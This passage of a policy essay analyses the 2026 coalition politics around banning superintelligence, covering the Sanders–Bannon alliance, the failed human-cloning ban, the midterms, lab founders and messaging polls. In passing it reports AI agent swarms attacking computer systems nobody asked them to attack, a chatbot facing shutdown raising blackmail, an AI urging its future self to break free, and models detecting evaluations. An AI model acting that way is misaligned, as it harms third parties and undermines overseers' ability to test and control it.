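The safety groups' refusal may not have produced the better offer, because Democrats won the House two weeks before Trahan's announcement and no longer needed to concede as much to Republicans. The offer was also still an outline, not a law. Waiting does little harm only if there is plenty of time, which many safety researchers doubted by November. Hashim and colleagues quote one of them, Paul Christiano, as giving roughly a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year. On that estimate, a law passed in summer 2026 could have been worth more than a better one passed in 2027.

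Leicht considers the more political reply that the safety groups may have no better allies, because Democrats are likely to write any AI law and can't easily build a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. He answers that the safety groups shouldn't all make the same bet. He wants many separate organisations, some acceptable to national-security hawks or pro-business moderates, so that at least one can support a deal that the others reject. That would give each politician someone to talk to, but it would also make it easier for Cruz or anyone else to offer one safety group just enough to split it from the rest.

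### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly, held in Washington on 15 September 2026, showed that allies can agree on the danger of AI and still want different laws. After Sanders repeated his warning about losing control of AI, Bannon praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk" (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). Both men also attacked the power of AI billionaires.

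Sanders and Bannon disagreed about who should act. Sanders wanted Congress to ban superintelligence and promised a bill the following week. Bannon preferred an executive action by Trump because he expected legislation to be enormously complicated and slow. He had a point, since the House was about to leave Washington until after the elections. But Trump had called the danger a hoax the day before. Any order he did sign would also last only until he or a later president cancelled it, a serious weakness in a ban that has to last through several governments.

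They were further apart on China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating AI at home, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. A government could combine export controls with talks, but Bannon's order would delay domestic limits until the quarantine was in place. The two men could share a stage without settling any of this, but someone drafting a joint bill would have to decide whether it instructed the president to seek a treaty, and would probably lose the support of one of them.

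### The campaign to ban human cloning

Congress faced a similar problem with human cloning. After Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, almost nobody in American politics defended cloning a baby. But some scientists wanted to clone human embryos for research, hoping to obtain stem cells that would match a patient's body. Removing the cells destroys the embryo, which opponents of abortion regarded as killing a human being.

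In 2001 Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, and Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat who opposed abortion, sponsored a bill to ban human cloning for both reproduction and research. The House voted 249 to 178 against a substitute that would have allowed research cloning, then passed the full ban on 31 July by 265 to 162. Sixty-three Democrats voted for the ban. So did Bernie Sanders, who supported abortion rights but distrusted the biotechnology industry's pursuit of profit.

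Other people on the left joined from outside Congress. Jeremy Rifkin, a veteran critic of biotechnology, gathered support from dozens of progressive writers and activists for a statement favouring a ban. Judy Norsigian, a co-author of the feminist health guide *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, worried that laboratories would need eggs from large numbers of women, who would have to take risky hormones to supply them. She wanted to outlaw cloned babies permanently but asked only for a moratorium on research cloning. Her objection to research cloning would have faded if scientists had found a safe source of eggs, but abortion opponents would still have objected because of the embryos.

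In the Senate, Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, sponsored a version of the full ban. A rival group that included Dianne Feinstein and Orrin Hatch, a Republican opponent of abortion, wanted to ban cloning to produce babies but allow it for research. Neither side had the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and neither bill reached a final vote. The House passed the full ban again in February 2003, by 241 to 155, but the Senate again did not act on it.

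The disagreement was clearest in 2007, when House Democrats proposed a bill that would have let scientists create cloned embryos but banned implanting them. It failed by 204 to 213. Abortion opponents abhorred the cloning of babies, but they voted against the bill because it would have required every cloned embryo to die. They thought that was worse than having no law. Congress has still not banned cloning a baby, although several states have.

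The same split stopped a United Nations treaty on human cloning. In 2001, France and Germany proposed a ban on cloning to produce babies, but the United States and its allies insisted that the ban also cover cloning for research. A UN committee voted 80 to 79 in 2003 to postpone the question, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

The campaign failed because two large groups agreed about the worst outcome, but each would accept only a law that the other found intolerable. Unreliable allies explain little of the failure, since Norsigian and Rifkin did not betray anyone and most abortion opponents never wavered. A bill on superintelligence could meet the same obstacle. AI safety advocates might accept a licensing system that let a company proceed once it had proved its system safe. Someone who thinks superintelligence is wrong in itself might see a licence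 as the state's approval of a wrong, and could reasonably vote against the bill.

Failing to agree on a ban matters more for superintelligence than it did for cloning. Congress could argue about cloning for years because nobody managed to clone a person in the meantime, but AI companies can keep building if supporters of a superintelligence ban spend years on its wording.

### The elections of November 2026

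On 3 November, local votes on data centres gave the coalition another chance to say no. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures across ten states, by Gage's count, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. A ballot measure suits people with different reasons particularly well, because someone worried about electricity bills and someone worried about extinction can cast the same vote. But a voter can also oppose a local data centre without opposing superintelligence. The results could still slow AI development. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

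Results for Congress were harder to interpret. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, whose network supported candidates of both parties who favoured safety rules. The network's Democrats did well, and Gage names four winners, including Scott Wiener in California. Among its Republicans, she names four losers and one winner, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Republicans backed by industry groups also did badly. Leading the Future, a network funded largely by venture capitalists and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, lost its three biggest contests, including a Senate race in South Carolina. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, finds that the crypto and AI industries' committees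 won safe races, but that most of the money they spent on competitive races went to losing candidates.

Nearly all of these results are what one would expect if AI money had made no difference. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, so almost any group that backed Democrats in close races would have done well. Two Democratic-leaning groups opposed 11 candidates in the general election, counting anyone on both groups' lists twice, and all of them lost. Most were Republicans.

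A few races help separate the effect of the money from the effect of party. In Florida's 25th district, the safety network supported the Republican, Scott Singer, and lost to the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, whom the industry network supported. In New York's 12th district, the safety side had spent $19 million on Alex Bores in the Democratic primary, by Leicht's figure, but he lost to the long-standing favourite. The industry also spent heavily against him. But Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat opposed by one of the two groups, lost in a year when his party was winning almost everywhere. Three races can't settle the question. A better test would compare candidates who received the money with similar candidates of the same party, in similar districts, who did not.

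The survey evidence on voters' motives is equally mixed. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more people said the same of other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times and Siena poll that let people name their most important issue in their own words, and fewer than 0.5% chose AI or data centres. The two results are compatible, since an issue can be a major factor in someone's vote without being the most important one. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests, which fits the polls better.

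The losses matter for the coalition's right wing, whatever caused them. Mike Rogers, who had called for slower AI development, lost in Michigan. Susan Collins in Maine and Jon Husted in Ohio, who had both moved some distance from Trump on AI or data centres, also lost. Republicans who study these races will find little proof that breaking with the president on AI wins elections, and the coalition now has fewer potential Republican allies in Congress.

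### What the new Congress will test

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but they don't agree on AI either. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) describe progressives who want moratoriums and protection for workers, business-friendly members who would rather pace development than ban it, and others who would start with disclosure rules or limits on addictive features. Another group has adopted the safety lobby's demands, such as independent audits. One party insider told them there was no plan, just "various tribes warring in the dark".

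A federal floor would remove the child-safety groups' and unions' main reason to oppose the FRONTIER Act, but it would give them little reason to campaign for it. They gained only one point each in the invented scores above, and a union with limited time might prefer to spend it on a bill about layoffs. If they lobby for audits of frontier models anyway, Leicht will have been too pessimistic about them. If they stay neutral, the safety advocates will have to find votes without them, probably over the companies' opposition. The industry trade group CCIA estimates, using its own assumptions, that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, so it is unlikely to welcome a bill that leaves stronger state laws in place.

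A bill to ban superintelligence, like the one Sanders promised, would be a harder test for the coalition. Its sponsors would have to settle the questions that the Statement on Superintelligence left open, and each answer might drive away a bloc of supporters.

How much the populist right matters will depend on Trump. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes and pass a bill. Hashim expects them to find four, and thinks Trump might be persuaded to sign. But if Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, including 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Bannon, who had wanted Trump to act alone, would then have to ask Republicans to overrule him.

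## Whether accepting the misalignment argument makes an ally more reliable

Several of the people who were among the first to take the misalignment argument seriously went on to found the companies now trying to build superintelligence. This is a reason to doubt that accepting the argument makes an ally more reliable. dr_s's case against the populist right depends on something like that idea, because it holds that allies leave when their reason for opposing superintelligence has little to do with the danger, which implies that people who fear the danger itself should stay. By that reasoning, in a fight over a veto, a senator who believed that superintelligence would escape everybody's control might seem a safer vote than one who merely disliked Sam Altman.

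### Founders who feared what they were building

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and told an interviewer the next year that AI was his number one risk for the century. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel at a party in 2010. Within weeks, Thiel gave them their first major investment. By then, Yudkowsky had spent years trying to work out how to make a superintelligent AI benevolent, without finding an answer that satisfied him.

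Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December, he and Musk, who had compared AI to "summoning the demon", launched OpenAI with several others. According to Justen, they wanted to keep Hassabis from creating an "AGI dictatorship". That worry is more about who controls AI than about whether anyone can control it. In 2021, seven senior people who reportedly did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough founded Anthropic. Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

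Musk signed FLI's March 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared. xAI had not yet built anything, so it would have lost little from a pause and might have caught up. When he launched xAI publicly that July, he said he would pause superintelligence if he could, but did not think it realistic. His signature could reflect real fear, commercial interest, or both.

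Most of these companies began partly because their founders distrusted an existing one. The founders cannot all have been the most careful, and each new company gave the others one more company to race against.

### The premise that reverses the conclusion

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives the fullest defence of building AI anyway. He rejects the idea that building it carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how developers train their systems, how well they can see what happens inside them, and whether they hold back a dangerous one, so a careful company can lower it. Such a company can also get its competitors to follow by publishing its safety methods and attracting the best recruits, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Justen adds that, on this view, only a company with the most advanced systems can do some of the necessary research or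 warn governments when something goes wrong across the industry.

This reasoning accepts that an AI system might escape control, but adds that somebody will probably build superintelligence anyway and that a careful builder would make the risk much lower. The argument depends heavily on these two premises, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer thinks a rival's superintelligence has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe and its own has a 15% chance. If the developer stays out, the risk is 30% multiplied by the chance that someone else builds superintelligence, whereas if it joins in, someone is certain to build it.

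| What the developer believes | Risk if it joins | It should join if the chance that others build anyway is above |
|---|---|---|
| It will finish first | 15% | 0.50 |
| It has a one-in-three chance of finishing first | 25% | 0.83 |
| The same, but rivals copy its precautions, which cuts their risk to 20% | 18% | 0.61 |
| Its precautions make no difference | 30% | Never |

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to the last row, though they would put the risk far higher than 30%. Amodei is around the third. All three could agree about why a system might pursue the wrong goals and still disagree about whether to found an AI company. The table also leaves out the benefits of AI, which matter a great deal to Amodei. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

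Amodei does not welcome a ban that would bind everyone, though a developer who builds only because others would do so anyway ought to. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes people can build it safely, but says his company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He has spent a decade working on the danger and still opposes the coalition's main demand, and many voters who see the danger but want to win the race would agree with him.

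The builders might carry on even if one of these premises became false. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get an atomic bomb first. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building one, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

The misalignment argument also assumes that people mind being replaced. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a "great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software). *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post along with reactions from readers who took it as approval of replacing humanity, including Geoffrey Miller, who thought Musk had revealed his real view. Musk may have meant only that people would be proud of what they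 had started. But anyone who did approve of replacing humanity could accept every step of the misalignment argument and be content with the outcome it predicts.

### The calls to slow down

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In his resignation post, which Geudens (2026) reproduces in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and he later suggested measures as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Kohout (2026) reports in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* that a colleague publicly backed his warning and was still working at Anthropic two weeks later. The two evidently agreed about the danger, but only Coxon thought it was a reason to leave.

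Their chief executive, Amodei, called for a slowdown that Saturday in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and gave two reasons. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m., and Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed it by 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

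Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries limit the pace of development, and that their governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting. Two days later, Altman added that progress would still be rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be".

Amodei also limited how long the slowdown could last. Berkowitz quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over Chinese companies, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. If the lead were nine months, he could accept a delay of at most nine months without China's agreement. The prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence has no such time limit.

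Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, thought this was not nearly enough. In a post quoted by Hashim and colleagues, he wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. He had worked towards advanced AI for his whole career and was heartbroken at the thought of giving it up. But he thought there was a very strong argument that if developers go on growing models instead of engineering them, "we will lose everything in the end".

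Amodei's demands have become stronger over time. He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made "little sense", because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) criticised people who had called for "extreme actions" without the evidence to justify them. By June, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause, and it planned to bring governments and rival companies together to see whether a coordinated one could work (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). AI safety advocates should want an ally whose demands grow as the evidence of danger grows.

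But his company's position had also changed. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race by September and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) had already noted in June how convenient a pause would be for a company whose revenue would continue while its competitors stood still. OpenAI and Musk's company, which were not in the lead, also backed the slowdown, but self-interest could explain that too, because a company that is behind benefits when the leader slows down. Self-interest could explain almost any position these companies took, so it doesn't help much in deciding whether they were sincere.

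### The reply that the companies could simply stop

David Sacks told Amodei and Altman to just slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. If they didn't, he would conclude that they wanted rules to protect them from competitors, or that the whole thing was an election stunt. Vice-President JD Vance said that anyone building Frankenstein should look inward before asking for regulation, and that "number one, you should stop".

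They had a point, since the companies could in theory slow down at any time, as ABC News noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman conceded that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before it worked on safety. But a company that stops alone barely reduces the chance that somebody builds superintelligence. An agreement among all the leading companies would reduce it much more, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. This is partly why Amodei asked for the government's help. Sacks told the companies to make an agreement but opposed the kind of government role that would make it easier to keep.

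Neither Sacks nor Vance was campaigning for a halt. Sacks had lobbied in May against even voluntary testing, and he suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Vance rejected calls to slow AI development and told Americans not to be scared (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). He also said the companies' appeals for regulation felt like "a bit of a trojan horse" (Rupar, 2026). Both men used the companies' fear as a premise for arguing that the companies were insincere. The misalignment argument can therefore be useful to people who oppose limits on AI and show no sign of believing the argument.

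What the companies gave up is a better test of sincerity. OpenAI postponed its stock market listing because, Altman said, it had so much safety work to do. Anthropic gave outside evaluators access. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a day in late September when OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more independent, and reporters revealed that its executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Quartz noted that in January Amodei had called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". Someone who sincerely accepts the misalignment argument but stands to earn a fortune has a strong motive to believe that careful building works.

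### Allies who took up the argument later

Some allies joined for reasons other than loss of control and began talking about it later. If accepting the misalignment argument made allies more reliable, their demands should then have become firmer, or at least harder to bargain away.

Bannon's record doesn't show that accepting the misalignment argument makes an ally more reliable. In June 2025 he was already telling his podcast audience that AI "must be stopped". Salon quoted him complaining that "the most irresponsible people" were building it to win eternal life, because they did not believe in the Judeo-Christian West, and for money and power. He had also recently called on Trump to nationalise Musk's SpaceX. He signed the call for a prohibition that October, but by May 2026 he was supporting the weaker demand for testing and approval. In September he praised Sanders's warning about losing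 control, but put cutting off China ahead of limits at home.

Bannon's strongest demands came before his clearest endorsement of the misalignment argument. He may have asked for less in May only as a tactic, because he thought Trump might agree to it. But someone who thought an American superintelligence was as dangerous as a Chinese one would have little reason to put off domestic limits. Bannon seems to have added the argument to his earlier reasons rather than replaced them with it.

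Joe Allen is harder to judge. In 2025 he told Salon that Alex Jones, the conspiracy broadcaster, took the idea of runaway AI progress "entirely too seriously", and that he himself took Bannon's talk of blasphemy less literally than Bannon did. He also said traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims had enormous apprehension about AI. A year later he warned an audience in Dallas about systems that had broken out and invaded other companies. Real incidents had occurred by then, so he may have changed his mind about the danger or may just have had better examples. Either way, the misalignment argument may have given him another reason for a position he already held.

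Mike Rogers, who credited Amodei's warning for his call to slow down, is the clearest case of someone changing what he demanded. But he was running in a close Senate race, which he lost, so there is no way to know how he would have voted.

Other people repeat the misalignment argument without basing their opposition on it. The left-wing magazine Current Affairs gave an article a headline that sounds like a short version of the argument, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, but in the summary it sets aside the question of extinction and asks why "ruthless private companies" should have such power. The Christian Broadcasting Network covered one AI system's message to its future self in CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026). Stories like these can make loss of control familiar to people who joined for other reasons, but they don't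 show that those people would still support a ban if their original complaint went away.

### Recognising an empty concession

On 29 September Trump obtained a one-page agreement from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which he called "morally binding". The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and largely leaves the companies to police themselves. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. In November he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves.

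An ally who accepts the misalignment argument has a specific reason to ask whether an agreement like this would stop a system that was trying to get around it. Outside evaluators are an improvement on trusting the company, but if Selsam is right that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, an honest evaluator with full access could still approve a dangerous system. An ally who joined because the companies seemed irresponsible might be satisfied once respectable outsiders were checking the companies' work.

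Distrust of the companies can also make an ally reliable in many cases, though. Before the accord existed, Karpf was already asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and people can doubt a voluntary promise without accepting the misalignment argument. The two reasons lead to different responses when a concession takes power away from the companies. Public ownership, for example, might satisfy someone who objects to private power, but not someone who accepts the misalignment argument.

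Allies who joined because of the misalignment argument could be reassured if a developer announced, wrongly, that it had learned to give a superintelligence the right goals. They would have the most reason to listen, and they would have to rely heavily on evidence from the developer, which would know more about its own systems than anyone else and could deceive itself as easily as the public. The announcement would not sway a Christian who thinks superintelligence is wrong in itself, and it would not address a union's concerns about jobs.

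## What a broad coalition costs in accuracy

A campaign that wants both that Christian and that union has to give each a reason to join, and the misalignment argument is seldom the most persuasive. Organisers therefore tend to start from whatever an audience already dislikes about AI. They recruit more people this way, but the recruits may understand the danger differently from the organisers.

### How a message changes

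Suppose an AI safety advocate presents the misalignment argument at a union hall. The members are puzzled by the part about goals but pay attention when the advocate mentions that a superintelligent system could do their jobs, so the advocate's next speech is mostly about jobs. The speech is accurate, since a machine that outperformed people at nearly everything probably would put them out of work. But it leaves out the claim about control, which is the main reason for a ban. A member who believed every word could reasonably conclude that a contract limiting the employer's use of AI would be enough. If that member repeats the speech to a friend, the friend can't tell from it what the advocate left out.

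Geoffrey Miller discussed the risk of extinction in his talk at the National Conservatism Conference, but he added arguments about work, marriage and religion chosen for that audience. He later defended this choice to Kaj Sotala on LessWrong. He wrote that conservatives care more on average about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, so those subjects get their attention. With liberals, he would talk about the gap between future AI trillionaires and everyone who had lost a job. He thought that finding a separate argument for each side would keep AI safety from becoming partisan.

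Sotala agreed with that plan but not with how Miller had carried it out, because a liberal who heard conservatives attack AI as a left-wing, globalist project might decide to support it for that reason. Miller had also told the conference that the big AI companies want people to form their closest relationships with AI systems, which Sotala thought was mostly untrue. He accepted that this was true of Grok's companions, but pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained their chatbots to refuse sexual role-play. When another commenter brought up Meta, he conceded that the claim fitted two companies.

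He suggested telling conservatives instead that chatbots were affecting relationships so badly that even liberals had begun to worry. That message would be more accurate and insult nobody, but it would still leave out loss of control. An audience that heard only this version would have good reason to restrict companion apps but no particular reason to ban superintelligence, whereas Miller's listeners had also heard about extinction.

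Liberals have so far become more worried about AI, the opposite of what Sotala feared. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Sotala was describing what might happen if opposition to AI became a conservative cause, which it has not, so these figures don't refute him. By the same reasoning, a conservative who notices that fear of extinction is now more common among liberals may treat that as a reason to dismiss it.

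Online, people who warn about AI are often under pressure to make their message more frightening. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had little success at first with one about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of blackmail. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Viewers who saw only the title probably came away with a less accurate idea of what had happened. Other sponsored videos leave out the direst forecasts. Hank Green, whose science channel ran a paid episode for the campaign group ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. That episode had 1.8 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had about 8,000.

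A hypothetical example shows when tailoring a message is worthwhile. Suppose the full misalignment argument persuades 10 people in a room of 100 to support a ban, and 8 of them would still support it after the government restricted chatbots for children. A talk about children persuades 30, but only 6 would still support the ban after that restriction. The talk about children wins far more support if the vote on the ban comes before the restriction, and slightly less if it comes after. It would win more in both cases if more than 8 of its 30 recruits stayed. Nobody seems to have measured what share of such recruits stay, though the choice between the two talks depends on it.

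### Three ways to build support

Some organisers want to recruit everyone who is unhappy about AI and explain the larger danger along the way. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that extinction was his main worry but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants advocates to seek out people who are anxious about their children or a nearby data centre. Alexander McCoy of Humans First calls problems with jobs, surveillance and children's safety "symptoms" of a system in which a few billionaires and executives are accountable to nobody.

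McCoy's diagnosis shows the difficulty with this approach. Left populists object to unaccountable billionaires, but a superintelligence run by an accountable public body could still escape control. Left populists also recruit through the same issues. In *AI Factions*, Gage describes them as treating harms such as deepfakes and job losses both as real concerns and as ways to introduce demands about wealth and power. A parent who joins because of chatbots may therefore meet two sets of organisers, each hoping to win the parent over to a different cause.

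The broad approach does seem to draw larger crowds. On 28 February 2026 PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, marched in London with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with present harms. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before. Some of the increase may be due to the eight months of AI news between the two protests.

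The marchers wanted different things. Pull the Plug wanted the British government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions, but an assembly might decide not to restrict superintelligence. One participant, philh, joined the chants of "Pause AI" but not "Stop the slop", because poor-quality AI content wasn't philh's concern (*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, 2026). philh would probably skip another march that PauseAI organised with a group philh disliked. This is only one marcher's account, but it shows that a broad protest can put off people who came because they were worried about extinction.

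**Explaining the danger first.** Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, had announced the march in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* (2026) and asked what other advocates thought. One of them replied on LessWrong that the main problem was getting people to understand four things:

- AI systems are steadily becoming more capable.
- The companies are trying to build something that would outthink any human, partly by having AI improve itself.
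- Nobody has a reliable science of shaping what such a system would want.
- Companies and countries are competing, so slowing down takes international coordination.

The commenter had found that even people who work at AI companies tend to picture a much better chatbot instead of something that could outmanoeuvre its opponents. Talking about present harms mostly gives them another wrong picture. The commenter would have felt differently if advocates already had a feasible policy that would help substantially and lacked only the votes. But the policies that would help are drastic, such as a treaty with China or a rule that no private individual may own more than eight of the processors that run AI. The commenter did not think governments would adopt such measures unless the people involved understood fairly accurately why they were necessary.

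This is a good argument about treaties but a weaker one about voters, because people can accept that AI may kill everyone and do nothing about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two, so over nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked at least two other issues higher. The commenter could fairly answer that ticking "likely" in a survey isn't the same as understanding the argument. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their lives.

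Yudkowsky and Soares reject a general campaign against AI. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, a supplement to their book, they welcome people with any opinion on AI art, drone warfare, self-driving cars or AI in schools. They ask only that nobody make agreement on those subjects a condition of working together on superintelligence. "Nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity", they write, though allies can pursue their other causes separately.

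Yudkowsky and Soares take the Cold War as their model. Washington and Moscow each considered the other a terrible threat, but they set up a direct line and cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons because both believed that a nuclear war would destroy them, despite their other disagreements. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise appeal first to everyone who does not want humanity to go extinct. The comparison fits the existing alliance less well, because many signers of the Statement on Superintelligence share the demand without basing it on the risk of extinction. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, with its 33 principles, is the kind of package that Yudkowsky and Soares advise against.

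Advocates who follow this advice never have to say anything they don't believe about marriage or billionaires. A group can also combine the approaches, as PauseAI did in London when it marched with Pull the Plug but kept its own name, sign-up page and demands.

### What the Seismic Foundation found

People who favour the broad approach often cite the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to get the public to act on AI risks. Reports in Transformer and The Inquirer misstate what its research measured. Transformer wrote that the foundation's polling put existential risk "last on the public's list of AI concerns across every demographic". The Inquirer reported that the public ranks it lowest, below job losses and the effect on relationships.

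*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) aimed to find out which messages would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. It tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the Statement on Superintelligence appeared. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

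The test ranked messages by how well they might move people to act, and a person can be terrified of extinction without finding any slogan about it compelling. The method also gives only relative scores, so one of the six themes would have come last even if all six had moved people strongly.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. But three messages are a small sample of what one could say about extinction, and a single badly written message can make a whole theme perform poorly, as an odd one about an AI therapist did for mental health. Existential risk also didn't come last in every group. It came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

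The figures on relationships and jobs come from an earlier survey by the Seismic Foundation, which questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues also write that around 60% of people in various polls, including Seismic's, are concerned about losing control of AI. People seem to have been about as worried about losing control as about jobs, but much less moved by appeals that mentioned control.

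Later polls suggest that worrying about extinction is no longer unusual. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that month that most Americans worry AI will act on its own to harm people, though they want companies to slow down rather than stop. For comparison, Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) found in June that 71% expected AI to mean fewer jobs. The questions are too different to rank these concerns against each other.

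The ranking changes again when pollsters ask about other fears. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. had people rate 16 concerns, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) covers a Chapman University survey in which Americans feared AI's effects on politics and the economy more than they feared climate change. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds that the wording changed the numbers a good deal, though negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

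None of these polls repeats the message test. Jain's comes closest because it shows how little a belief in extinction affected voters' priorities, and it supports Seismic's view. But it came before September, when Amodei and other AI executives called for slower development after AI agents had attacked outside computer systems. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people respond to dangers they can easily picture. If they are right, news of the attack should have made messages about control more effective.

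They also report that people in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw them as a reason for political action and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Children may be a better subject for a campaign, and the paper describes how one might lead to rules on catastrophic risk. Outrage over a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot could produce mandatory testing, independent audits and legal liability, which governments could later apply to more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the process could stop at age limits on chatbots. The campaign would then have used up the public's anger on a law that did nothing about superintelligence.

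### Words that mean several things

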